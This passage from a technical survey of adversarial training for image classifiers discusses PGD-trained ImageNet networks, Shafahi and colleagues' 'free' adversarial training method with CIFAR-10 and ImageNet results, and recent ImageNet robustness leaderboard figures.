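Denoising added only about three points, so most of the robustness came from the training. Accuracy fell by 13 points as the attack went from 10 to 2,000 steps, so a ten-step test can badly overstate robustness. Accuracy levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which makes these figures much more reliable than the ones for logit pairing.

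Kannan and colleagues had reached only 3.9% robust accuracy with plain PGD training. Xie and colleagues used a larger network, larger batches and more attack steps, but leaving out clean images was probably important too. Xie and Yuille later found that removing clean images from such training nearly doubled robust accuracy.

A network based on this method won a 2018 defense competition with 50.6% accuracy, ahead of 40.8% for the runner-up. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly against all 48 attackers. The attackers had no access to the network and could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels.

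The white-box results measure robustness against a fairly weak attacker, who must make the model predict a class picked at random from the 1,000 for each image. An attacker who accepts any wrong label would succeed more often.

### Free adversarial training

Few organizations had 128 GPUs available, so Shafahi and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the extra gradient computations. The backward pass through the network that computes the parameter gradient can also produce the input gradient with almost no extra computation. Their method uses both gradients at once, updating the parameters to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it.

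Each image gets only one attack step each time its batch is used, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row. It also divides the number of passes through the data by m, which keeps the total number of updates the same. The perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, just five more than ordinary training. Clean accuracy was 86.0% and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the 2017 network. On ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer network on a single workstation with four GPUs in about two days. These results are for untargeted attacks at smaller budgets, so they can't be compared with those of Xie and colleagues:

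| Training | ε | Clean | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2/255 | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.2% | 31.8% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 4/255 | 64.1% | 36.3% |

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, two-step PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as free training, but its robust accuracy was over four percentage points higher.

Wong and colleagues objected that free training added no computing time only in comparison with a slow version of ordinary training. Free training still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, while a well-optimized program could train an ordinary network in minutes. Their one-step method with a random start was faster than free training. *SORA* (2026) still describes free training in its account of fast methods.

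### ImageNet robustness in 2025 and 2026

The usual ImageNet test now allows untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. *VanillaBench* lists 30 robust networks for this test, which average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best, a large Swin transformer modified with MeanSparse, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is nearly twice that of Shafahi and colleagues' free-trained network at the same ε, even though AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD.

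Clean accuracy has improved as well. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best robust network is now more accurate on clean images than Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary 50-layer network, which scored 76.0%, but it is also much larger. It is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which scored 91.0%. The leaderboard has no ImageNet entries from 2025 or 2026, so it doesn't show any progress made in those years.
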